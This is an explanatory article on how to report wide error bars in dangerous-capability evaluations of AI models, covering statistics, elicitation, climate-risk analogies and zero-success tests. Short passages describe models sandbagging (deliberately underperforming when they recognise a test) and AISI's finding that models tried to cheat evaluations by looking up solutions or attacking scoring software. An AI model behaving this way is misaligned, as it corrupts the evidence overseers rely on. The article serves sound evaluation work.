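# Reporting wide error bars on dangerous capability evaluations without implying safety

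## What these evaluations measure and what their error bars leave out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the most advanced models, usually before release. Most concern biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, or work a model does on its own, such as AI research. The results often have wide error bars because the tests are expensive and use few tasks, attempts or human participants. Readers can then mistake "not shown to be dangerous" for "shown to be safe", or wrongly treat every wide range as evidence of danger.

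The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills on "ranges", which are simulated company networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, described the hardest one so far, Zero Energy. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

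Biology evaluations usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two uplift studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the whole sequence of steps.

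The best-known measure of autonomous software work is the "time horizon" from METR, an independent evaluation group. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people from a second to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how much human labour a model can replace at that success rate, and has little to do with how long the model itself runs.

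These numbers matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Some companies' frameworks require a listed set of safeguards or security measures for a model that reaches the threshold. Others call for a further assessment, of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Either way, the developer has to judge whether the model is above or below the threshold from a test result that is a range.

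### The terms for an imprecise result

Suppose evaluators draw 40 tasks at random from a large pool of hacking tasks and let a model try each one once. The model succeeds twice. The point estimate, the single best figure from the test, is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The error bar, or interval, is the range of values the evaluators report around it, and they have to say which kind of interval they mean.

A 95% confidence interval for this result runs from about 0.6% to 17%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true success rate. People often misread it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. A credible interval does give that probability, but it requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test. With a prior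 that makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, the 95% credible interval runs from about 1.5% to 16.5%. A prior based on the scores of similar models would give a different interval.

An upper bound is the highest capability still compatible with the result at a stated level of confidence. Here the 95% upper bound is about 15%. A model with a true success rate above that would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding so rarely. The bound is lower than the confidence interval's upper end of 17% because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between two ends, while a one-sided bound puts it all at the upper end. If the developer has set the threshold at a 20% success rate on this test, the evaluators can rule out with 95% confidence that the model has crossed it, but they could not do so if the threshold were 10%.

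### Sampling error and systematic error

All of these figures describe sampling error, the variation that comes from which tasks were drawn and how the model happened to perform on them. METR, for example, calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling its task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times and measuring how much the result changes. In a January note, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who wrote the note did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

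Systematic error is a fault in the set-up that pushes the result in the same direction every time. More data shrinks sampling error (four times as many attempts roughly halve the width of an interval) but doesn't reduce systematic error. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a large survey with the 2024 US presidential vote, state by state. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the error in Donald Trump's share was within the usual two standard deviations. In California and Texas, which had some of the biggest samples, it exceeded ten, because the intervals were narrow but the estimates were still wrong. The same could happen with the invented hacking test. With 200 successes in 4,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to roughly 4.3% to 5.7% and look conclusive, even if the evaluators had set the model up badly.

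Weak elicitation is probably the best-documented fault. Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to get a model to show its best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an old case in which testers first reported that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the software flaws in one benchmark. Another team gave the same model better tools and got 71% on a single attempt. No sampling interval around 5% would have indicated that the model could score that high.

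Computing budgets matter as much today. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They found that low scores at a tight budget can reflect the set-up rather than the model's ability. The effect can be large. AISI estimated in *More compute, more capability* that one recent model could complete cyber tasks around 40 minutes long with an 80% success rate when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks around 4 hours long at the same rate when given 50 million. A larger budget does not always help, though. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

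The error from unrepresentative tasks is harder to quantify. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, well defined and easy to score by computer, unlike much real work. When METR applied its method to tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, it got time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. In biology, experts may test only the step they consider an attacker's bottleneck, and the model may turn out to help with a different one.

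A model may also score below its true ability. It may refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and evaluators who count refusals as failures will understate what an attacker could get by working round that training. Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, is a more troubling possibility. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to check low scores for both problems, and to keep versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions for testing.

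### Why successes and failures carry different weight

If a model breaks into a network during an evaluation, it has shown that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have been held back by too small a budget, clumsy tools or a poor prompt. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but that no amount of testing by current methods can establish an upper bound. This matters a great deal for a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) that rests on a model's failures.

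Barnett and Thiergart's claim is compatible with the 15% upper bound above because the two bounds concern different things. The 15% limits how often this model would succeed at tasks from this pool with these tools and this budget. Barnett and Thiergart mean the most that anyone could ever get the model to do, or that it could do acting on its own. They concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. That may be feasible against amateurs, but it is much less so against a state, or against anyone once the model itself has leaked.

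A failure after a large token budget, with performance no longer rising as the budget grows, is much stronger evidence than a failure in a short run. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound, and is trying to work out the smallest budgets at which a failure becomes informative. No model it tested could finish an earlier range, The Last Ones, on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure on 5 million would have been almost uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more informative, if only because two other models succeeded there, which shows that the range can be solved.

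A model can appear to complete a task by cheating, for instance by looking up the solution online or attacking the scoring software, so a success counts as proof of ability only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, and AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, so few of the attempts are likely to have inflated a score.

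Even a genuine success may overstate the danger, because tests are often easier than the real thing. Zero Energy had automated protection software but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons. Zorz also noted a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. Laboratory trials with human volunteers are also biased towards overstating the danger, because the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which an actual attacker would have to find.

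### Three readings of a wide interval

A wide interval that extends past the threshold does not show that a model is safe, although some readers infer safety from the lack of proof. In the invented test with a threshold of 10%, two successes in 40 are quite compatible with a model that has crossed it. The model may still be safe, but showing that requires further evidence, such as an upper bound below the threshold together with good reason to think that the evaluators elicited the model's full capability.

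Most wide intervals still exclude many possibilities, so readers who dismiss an imprecise test as worthless are usually wrong. Two successes in 40 exclude a success rate of one half. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of eleven, but as far as sampling error goes, it still excludes a time horizon of ten minutes or of a month. Occasionally a result does tell readers little or nothing. AISI once ran a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, so failing it carried no information about the model's ability. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

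Wide error bars don't always mean that the danger is greater than the point estimate suggests. It may be greater, since weak elicitation and sandbagging both push scores down. More uncertainty can also raise the chance that the model has crossed a threshold if the point estimate is well below it, but can lower that chance if the estimate is already above it.

The errors that an interval leaves out can also overstate capability. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sources of uncertainty in its time horizons. The published intervals account for the choice of tasks, which often changes the estimates by a factor of two in either direction, but not for the noise in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. When researchers had estimated a task's length without timing anyone, only about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true value. Correcting for this noise might lower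 the 50% horizons of the leading models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Most other reasonable changes to the analysis also lowered those horizons, but generally left them inside the published intervals. Even replacing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

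## Working out whether more uncertainty means more risk

Suppose evaluators score a model's dangerous capability on an invented scale. Their best estimate is 50, and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. If the developer's capability threshold is 70, the chance that the model has crossed it is 2.3%. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 raises that chance to 15.9%, although the best estimate is still 50. With a threshold of 40, the same doubling lowers the chance from 84% to 69%.

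### The rule for a bell curve

One formula produces all four figures. Call the centre of the estimate μ, its standard deviation σ and the threshold T. The chance of crossing is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The only thing that matters is the distance from the centre to the threshold, counted in standard deviations. A threshold of 70 is two standard deviations above the centre when σ is 10 and only one when σ is 20, so more of the wider curve lies beyond it. A threshold of 40 starts one standard deviation below the centre and ends up half of one below, so less of the wider curve lies above it.

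More uncertainty raises the chance of crossing the threshold T if T lies above the centre μ, and lowers it if T lies below. As σ grows, the chance changes at a rate of φ((T − μ)/σ) × (T − μ)/σ², where φ is the height of the bell curve. Because φ is always positive, the rate has the same sign as T − μ. If T equals μ, the chance is 50% whatever the value of σ. For any other threshold, the chance moves towards 50% as σ grows.

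Widening the error bar raises the chance of crossing a threshold by far the most, proportionally, when the threshold is distant. With a threshold of 90, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 multiplies the chance about 700 times, from 0.003% to 2.3%. With a threshold of 55, the same doubling raises it only from 31% to 40%. When evaluators report a tiny chance of crossing, that figure therefore depends heavily on the width of their error bar, and if the bar covers only sampling error, the true chance could be many times larger.

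The rule also works for distributions of other shapes, as long as the extra uncertainty stretches the whole distribution evenly about one fixed point, which then takes the place of the centre. Many kinds of extra uncertainty don't stretch the distribution this way.

### Spreads that make a crossing less likely

Economists have a precise term for a distribution that becomes more dispersed around the same mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, started from several plausible meanings of "more variable". One was to add noise that averages zero whatever the original value. Another was to move probability from the middle of the distribution into both tails without changing the mean, if necessary many times over. They proved that the two amount to the same thing, and that both amount to a change that no risk-averse person would welcome. Such a change is a mean-preserving spread.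 (The original proof contained an error, which Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected without having to change any of the conclusions.)

One distribution can have the same mean as another and a larger variance without being a mean-preserving spread of it. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that in such cases some risk-averse people will prefer the distribution with the larger variance. Many pairs of distributions with the same mean can't be ranked this way, so two evaluators can disagree about which of two results is more uncertain without either making a mistake.

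Adding uncertainty without changing the mean (a mean-preserving spread) doesn't necessarily raise the chance of crossing a high threshold. Suppose evaluators think a model's true score is either 30 or 70, with equal chances, because they can't tell whether a poor result came from the model or from bad tools. The mean is 50, and the chance that the score exceeds 65 is 50%. They then realise that the higher score could as easily be 60 or 80. The mean is still 50, but the chance of exceeding 65 has halved to 25%.

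Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) based their definition of a spread on this kind of change, which alters the probabilities at just three points. Its effect on the chance of crossing a threshold reverses at 70, the value that the evaluators split, rather than at the mean. The chance falls for thresholds between 60 and 70, and rises from zero to 25% for thresholds between 70 and 80.

If they now split the 30 as well, into 20 and 40, each of the four scores has a 25% chance. The chance of exceeding 35 rises from the original 50% to 75%, even though 35 is below the mean. So the bell-curve rule gives the wrong answer on both sides of the centre. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out in a footnote that two spreads in a row can leave no single pivot, as happens here.

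Beliefs with two humps are common in this field. Evaluators who suspect that a model is sandbagging, or that their tools limited its performance, have one estimate of its capability if the test worked and a much higher one if it didn't. They should add up the probability above the threshold directly instead of relying on the rule.

A mean-preserving spread never reduces the average overshoot, whatever the threshold. The overshoot is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, counted as zero when the score falls short. In the example with a threshold of 65, the evaluators began with a 50% chance of an overshoot of 5, which averages 2.5. Splitting the 70 cut the chance of a crossing to 25% but raised the possible overshoot to 15, so the average rose to 3.75.

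### Holding the mean or the median fixed

The centre of a bell curve is both its mean and its median, the value with half the probability on each side. In a skewed distribution the two differ, so the effect of adding uncertainty depends on which one is held fixed. The lognormal distribution is the usual example. It looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, can't go below zero, and has a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. It suits quantities that people compare as ratios, such as the length of task a model can complete.

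Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm, and let the threshold be four times the central value. If the central value is a fixed median, the chance of crossing the threshold is 1 − Φ(ln 4/s), which rises towards 50% as s grows. If it is a fixed mean, the chance is 1 − Φ(ln 4/s + s/2). Because the s/2 term grows with s, this chance peaks at about 4.8%, when s is √(2 ln 4) or roughly 1.67, and then falls back towards zero.

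| Spread (s) | 95% range reaches this factor above and below the median | Chance of crossing, mean fixed | Chance of crossing, median fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.67 | 26 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 360 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 18,000 | 0.27% | 39% |

The fall happens because the median must drop for the mean to stay the same. At the peak the median is a quarter of the mean, and when s is 3 it is about 1% of the mean. Nearly all the probability is then close to zero, and a very small chance of enormous values keeps the mean from falling. Few evaluators would say this describes their beliefs about a model.

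In practice, the fall matters mostly for thresholds close to the estimate. If the threshold is four times the mean, the chance of crossing it peaks only when the 95% range spans a factor of nearly 700 from bottom to top. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of only 11. But if the threshold is only 20% above the mean, the chance peaks at a factor of about 11, and any further uncertainty lowers it. The claim that "more uncertainty means more risk" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says which central figure stays fixed.

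### Whether a weak test leaves the centre where it was

All the calculations so far changed the width of an estimate but kept its centre fixed. This is often wrong for a noisy test, because weak evidence should leave evaluators close to what they believed beforehand.

If a model has a 20% prior chance of having some dangerous capability, then on average 200 out of 1,000 such models have it. A good test that detects the capability 90% of the time and never gives a false positive finds 180 of them and misses 20. The 800 models without the capability also test negative, so 20 of the 820 negatives are wrong, and a model that tests negative has a 2.4% chance of having the capability. A poor test that detects it only 30% of the time, also with no false positives, misses 140. Then 140 of the 940 negatives are wrong, and a model that tests negative has a 14.9% chance of having the capability.

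With a prior p and a detection rate d, the chance that the model has the capability after a negative result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If d is zero, this equals p. A failure on AISI's range The Last Ones with only 5 million tokens would come close to this case.

The negative result from the poor test is still evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 20%. Whether the remaining chance is worrying depends mostly on the prior. If the prior was 2%, the chance after the poor test is 1.4%, which many developers would accept. If the prior was 60%, perhaps because a similar model had already shown the capability, the chance is still 51%. Readers couldn't distinguish these cases if the report contained only the sentence "we found no evidence of the capability".

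A poor test also makes a positive result less convincing. If both tests wrongly flag 10% of the models that lack the capability, a positive from the good test means a 69% chance that the model has it, while a positive from the poor test means a 43% chance. People who want to treat every imprecise result as a warning tend to overlook this.

A poor test also doesn't make the models more dangerous on average. In the earlier example without false positives, the good test has an 18% chance of a positive result, after which the capability is certain, and an 82% chance of a negative result, after which the probability of the capability is 2.4%. Weighted by the chance of each result, these probabilities average 20%, which is the prior. The poor test's probabilities also average 20%, but the developer who uses it knows less about which models need safeguards.

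The same thing happens on a continuous scale. In the earlier example, the reading was 50 and the threshold was 70. Suppose the evaluators had expected a score of about 65, give or take 10, based on results from similar models. If the test has a standard error of 10, they should lower their estimate to 57.5, and the chance that the true score is above the threshold is 3.9%. If the standard error is 20, they should lower it only to 62, and the chance is 18.6%. If they had expected about 30, give or take 10, the chance would be below 0.01% with either test. The figures at the start of this section, 2.3% and 15.9%, are based on the reading alone, which is correct only if every score was equally plausible beforehand.

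### From the chance of crossing to expected harm

The chance that a model crosses the threshold doesn't reflect how far past it the model might be. Someone who cares about the amount of harm will want the expected harm, which is the average harm across capability levels, weighted by the probability of each level. Expected harm can go up while the chance of crossing goes down.

The usual argument that uncertainty is bad in itself depends on harm being convex, meaning that each extra step in capability adds at least as much harm as the step before. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A mean-preserving spread therefore never lowers the expected value of a convex loss, wherever the threshold is. If harm is the square of the score, for instance, its expected value is the mean squared plus the variance. With a mean of 50, raising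 the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises the expected harm from 2,600 to 2,900. When the evaluators split the 70 into 60 and 80, the expected harm rises from 2,900 to 2,950, while the chance of exceeding 65 halves.

Climate researchers have made the most use of this argument. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) wrote *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* to answer people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions. They simulated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, using lognormal distributions with the mean fixed at 3 °C. They fixed the mean because fixing the most likely value would have let the mean rise along with the spread, making the two effects impossible to separate.

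When Lewandowsky and colleagues raised the standard deviation from 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C, the chance of more than 5 °C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2 °C, which they label "safe", also rose, from 0.9% to 42.5%. They argue that the damage from high warming grows fast enough to outweigh this greater chance of low warming. With damage equal to the square of the warming, average damage in their simulations rose from about 9.3 to 14.8. With a roughly quadratic damage function that the economist William Nordhaus favoured, expected damage about doubled.

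Their argument about expected damage is sound if damage is convex and the mean stays fixed. Their claim about high temperatures needs more care, because the chance of exceeding 5 °C under the lognormal formula peaks at 15.6%, when the standard deviation is 4 °C, and falls if uncertainty increases further. Their simulations stopped short of that peak. They allow for this by claiming a higher chance only above some temperature, but they don't work out what that temperature is.

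They extend the argument to disagreement among experts. They hold the experts' average probability of crossing a temperature threshold at 20% and correctly show that more disagreement makes very high individual estimates more common. But this doesn't raise the overall probability. A reader who gives every expert equal weight ends up with 20% whether the panel agrees on 20% or splits evenly between 10% and 30%.

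Lewandowsky and colleagues also conclude that any reduction in uncertainty from further research will lower expected damage. This holds only if the research leaves the mean unchanged, and research usually changes it. Suppose evaluators could learn from a perfect test whether the score was 30 or 70. The expected harm, measured as the square of the score, would become either 900 or 4,900. The average of those is 2,900, the same as before the test. Information reduces expected harm when people act on it, for example by adding safeguards if the model scored 70.

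### How a symmetric error becomes a skewed one

Uncertainty about harm may have a different shape from the measurement error, as it does for climate sensitivity. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used the formula ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f), where ΔT₀ is the warming of about 1.2 °C that doubled carbon dioxide would cause by itself, and f measures the feedbacks that amplify it, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. They took f to be about 0.65, with a symmetric, bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of 0.13. One standard deviation below the centre gives 2.5 °C of warming, the centre gives 3.4 °C, and one standard deviation above gives 5.5 °C, because equal increases in f add more warming as f approaches 1.

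This is a real case of a fixed median. However uncertain f is, there is a 50% chance that the warming exceeds 3.4 °C, while the upper tail grows with the uncertainty. Warming of more than 8 °C requires f above 0.85, which is 0.2 above the centre. If the error in f doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of this goes from 2.3% to 15.9%, the same figures as for the threshold of 70, because the threshold again moves from two standard deviations away to one. (The second figure includes about four percentage points for values of f above 1, which would mean a runaway warming that Roe and Baker call unphysical.)

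Better measurements help less than one might expect. The chance of warming between 4.5 °C and 8 °C is about 18% with either error. Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding the feedbacks would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity much.

Evaluators can check for a similar effect by asking what quantity their score is used to estimate. An error that is symmetric in the score may be heavily skewed in that quantity. The central estimate is then a median, so the fixed-median column of the table applies. When the median of a lognormal is fixed, more spread raises its mean, so expected harm rises even if harm is proportional to capability rather than convex in it.

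### The dispute over fat tails

If harm grows quickly enough, outcomes far out in the tail can account for most of the expected harm. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributed around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less. He added that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely by that definition.

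The economist Martin Weitzman started his argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) from a standard result in statistics. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is known, very large values are extremely rare. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from a limited number of observations, the correct distribution is Student's t. This distribution has fat tails, which means the probability of extreme values falls off as a power of their size, much more slowly than in a bell curve.

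The difference is large enough to matter in an evaluation. Suppose the evaluators with a reading of 50 had estimated their standard error of 10 from only five runs. If they account for their uncertainty about that standard error, with no prior view of its size, the chance of crossing 70 rises from 2.3% to 5.8%, and the chance of crossing 90 rises from 0.003% to 0.8%. More runs would shrink the gap at any particular threshold, but Weitzman argued that no finite amount of data removes it at every threshold, because by definition people have hardly any observations of extreme events.

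Weitzman then combined the fat tail with a common economic assumption, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As catastrophes get worse, their probability falls as a power of their size, but the value of the lost consumption grows exponentially, so the product of the two grows without limit. To get a finite answer, he imposed a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Under one set of assumptions, this minimum was about 1% of today's consumption, or about 0.1% if society's survival was worth ten times as much. As the minimum approaches zero, the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one guaranteed unit in the future grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

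He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could be quite misleading for climate change, because the answer depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about. He illustrated this with a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance above 20 °C, which he acknowledged were extremely crude guesses. He thought the only legitimate way out was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

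Nordhaus, who had pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, disagreed. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. He set out the objections in detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One objection is that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough relative to how strongly people dislike very low consumption. In Nordhaus's simplified version, where k measures how thin the tail is and α how risk-averse people are, the expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 it is finite, and with k = 1 and α = 3.5 it is infinite, although the tail is fat in both cases.

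He also thought it absurd to place infinite value on avoiding zero consumption. If an asteroid could wipe out all consumption and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion, the theorem's assumptions imply that the world should pay, however small the probability of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Societies don't behave like that, and it is hard to argue that they should.

Perhaps the most useful objection for anyone writing up a test is that the theorem leaves out policy. A tail can dominate the expected loss and still have no bearing on what to do. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their probability shouldn't affect the budget for deflecting the others. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using a building code that sets how far houses must be from a fault line. The analyst plans for the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000,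 and sees whether the recommended distance levels off. The dismal theorem describes the case in which it never does. If it does level off, the analysis still works, though the tail may be important.

Weitzman had already answered some of this in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and said that limiting the damage or cutting off the tail would easily remove the infinity. But the answer would then be a large number that depended on exactly where the analyst set the limit, and nobody knows where to set it. He also noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models.

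They also argued about whether society could wait, see how bad things were getting and correct course. Weitzman thought the belief that it could was closer to an article of faith than a scientific argument, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. For an AI model, the answer depends on how it was released. A developer can take a model off its own servers within hours, but can't recall published weights.

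Nordhaus concluded in 2010 that nobody had yet found a convincing real case of the theorem, in climate data or in the historical record of economic disasters, though he thought tail events were sometimes extremely important. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) adds that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. The infinite result looks like a product of its assumptions, but Weitzman's weaker claim, that the answer can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice about the tail, survives the objections. Analysts can test for this dependence by changing that choice and reporting the effect on the result.

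### When harm is not convex

If harm isn't convex, more uncertainty can reduce the expected harm. In the simplest case, models below the threshold do no harm and models above it all do the same amount. The expected harm is then that amount multiplied by the chance of crossing the threshold. If the uncertainty is a bell curve centred above the threshold, widening the curve lowers that chance, and so lowers the expected harm.

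Harm may also rise and then level off, for instance because a model that can already do everything an attacker needs adds little harm by improving. Suppose the squared loss from before stops growing at a score of 70. When the evaluators split the 70 into 60 and 80, the expected harm falls from 2,900 to 2,575, because the 80 is no worse than the 70 and the 60 is better. A ceiling on harm also rules out an infinite expected loss, however fat the tail. It can even reverse the usual ranking of distributions. In the table, if the mean is fixed and anything above four times the mean is equally bad, the estimate with a spread of 5 has less than a tenth of the expected harm of the estimate with a spread of 1.

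Nobody has measured how harm from AI models grows with capability, and in simple models of an attack, uncertainty about capability can either raise or lower the average chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model gets each one right with probability p, so the whole attack succeeds with probability p⁵, which is convex in p. If p is known to be 0.5, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, it succeeds 16% of the time on average, so the uncertainty makes success about five times as likely. Now suppose the attack has a single step, but the attacker can try it ten times and needs only one success. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which flattens out quickly as p rises. If p is known to be 0.5, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time, but if p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average drops to about 95%.

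## Reporting a test with few or no successes

If a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, its measured success rate is 0%, but its true rate may be much higher. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Evaluators who report "0 out of 10" should therefore also report an upper bound on the true rate.

### The upper bound after zero successes

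Let p be the true success rate and n the number of attempts, and assume the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule always slightly overstates the bound, which makes it a conservative estimate. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

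| Attempts | 95% upper bound, no successes | 95% upper bound, one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These are one-sided bounds. Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval, whose upper end is 31% for 0 successes in 10 attempts, so the write-up should state which kind it uses.

One success raises the upper bound by only about half, but it also moves the lower bound off zero.

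The upper bound isn't a best guess. A model with a 1% success rate fails ten attempts in a row 90% of the time, so 0 out of 10 fits a harmless model very well. How likely the higher rates are depends on what the evaluators believed before the test.

### One attempt or many

An attacker may be able to try again, and retrying can be inexpensive. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

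The upper bound is less reassuring than it seems. A model whose success rate equals the upper bound has a 5% chance of failing all n attempts, so an attacker who makes n attempts with it has a 95% chance of at least one success. After 300 straight failures, evaluators can say that the model succeeds on no more than 1% of attempts, but they can't rule out a 95% chance of success for someone who tries 300 times. To show that an attacker with 50 attempts has at most a 5% chance, they would need about 2,900 straight failures.

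All this assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. If a model always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate is 5%, but 50 attempts at one randomly chosen task have only a 5% chance of producing a success. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance, that figure would be 92%. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by trying each task several times and reporting whether the successes are spread across many tasks or come from a few.

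Retrying may also be harder outside the laboratory, where a failed first attempt can alert a network's defenders. In an earlier assessment, AISI noted that its cyber ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Planning a test that can rule something out

Some tests are too small to show that a model is below a capability threshold, whatever the result. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, ten attempts aren't enough, because even ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Evaluators would need at least 29 attempts.

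*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate p₀ and assume that the model's true rate is at least that high. They reject this assumption only if a model with a rate of p₀ would rarely have so few successes. With p₀ at 5% and the usual 5% significance level, 59 attempts without a success are enough to reject it.

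That design has low statistical power, which here means the probability of ruling out the capability when the model is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1% gets through 59 attempts without a success only 55% of the time. Planning 93 attempts and allowing one success raises the power to 76%, and planning 124 attempts and allowing two raises it to 87%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

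The evaluators have to choose one of these designs in advance. If they check after 59 attempts, continue to 93 if the model doesn't pass, and then to 124 if it still doesn't, they give a dangerous model three chances to look safe. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would pass at one of the three checks about 9% of the time, not 5%.

Evaluators can check results repeatedly if they use a sequential test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, in which evaluators update a running score after every attempt. The score is the logarithm of how much better the results fit a low success rate than the threshold rate. If the low rate is 1% and the threshold is 5%, each failure adds 0.04 and each success subtracts 1.61. With a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model and 80% power, evaluators can stop and rule out the capability when the score reaches 2.77. This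 takes 68 failures in a row, or 108 attempts if the model succeeds once along the way. They also stop if the score falls to a lower limit, and conclude that they can't rule out the capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

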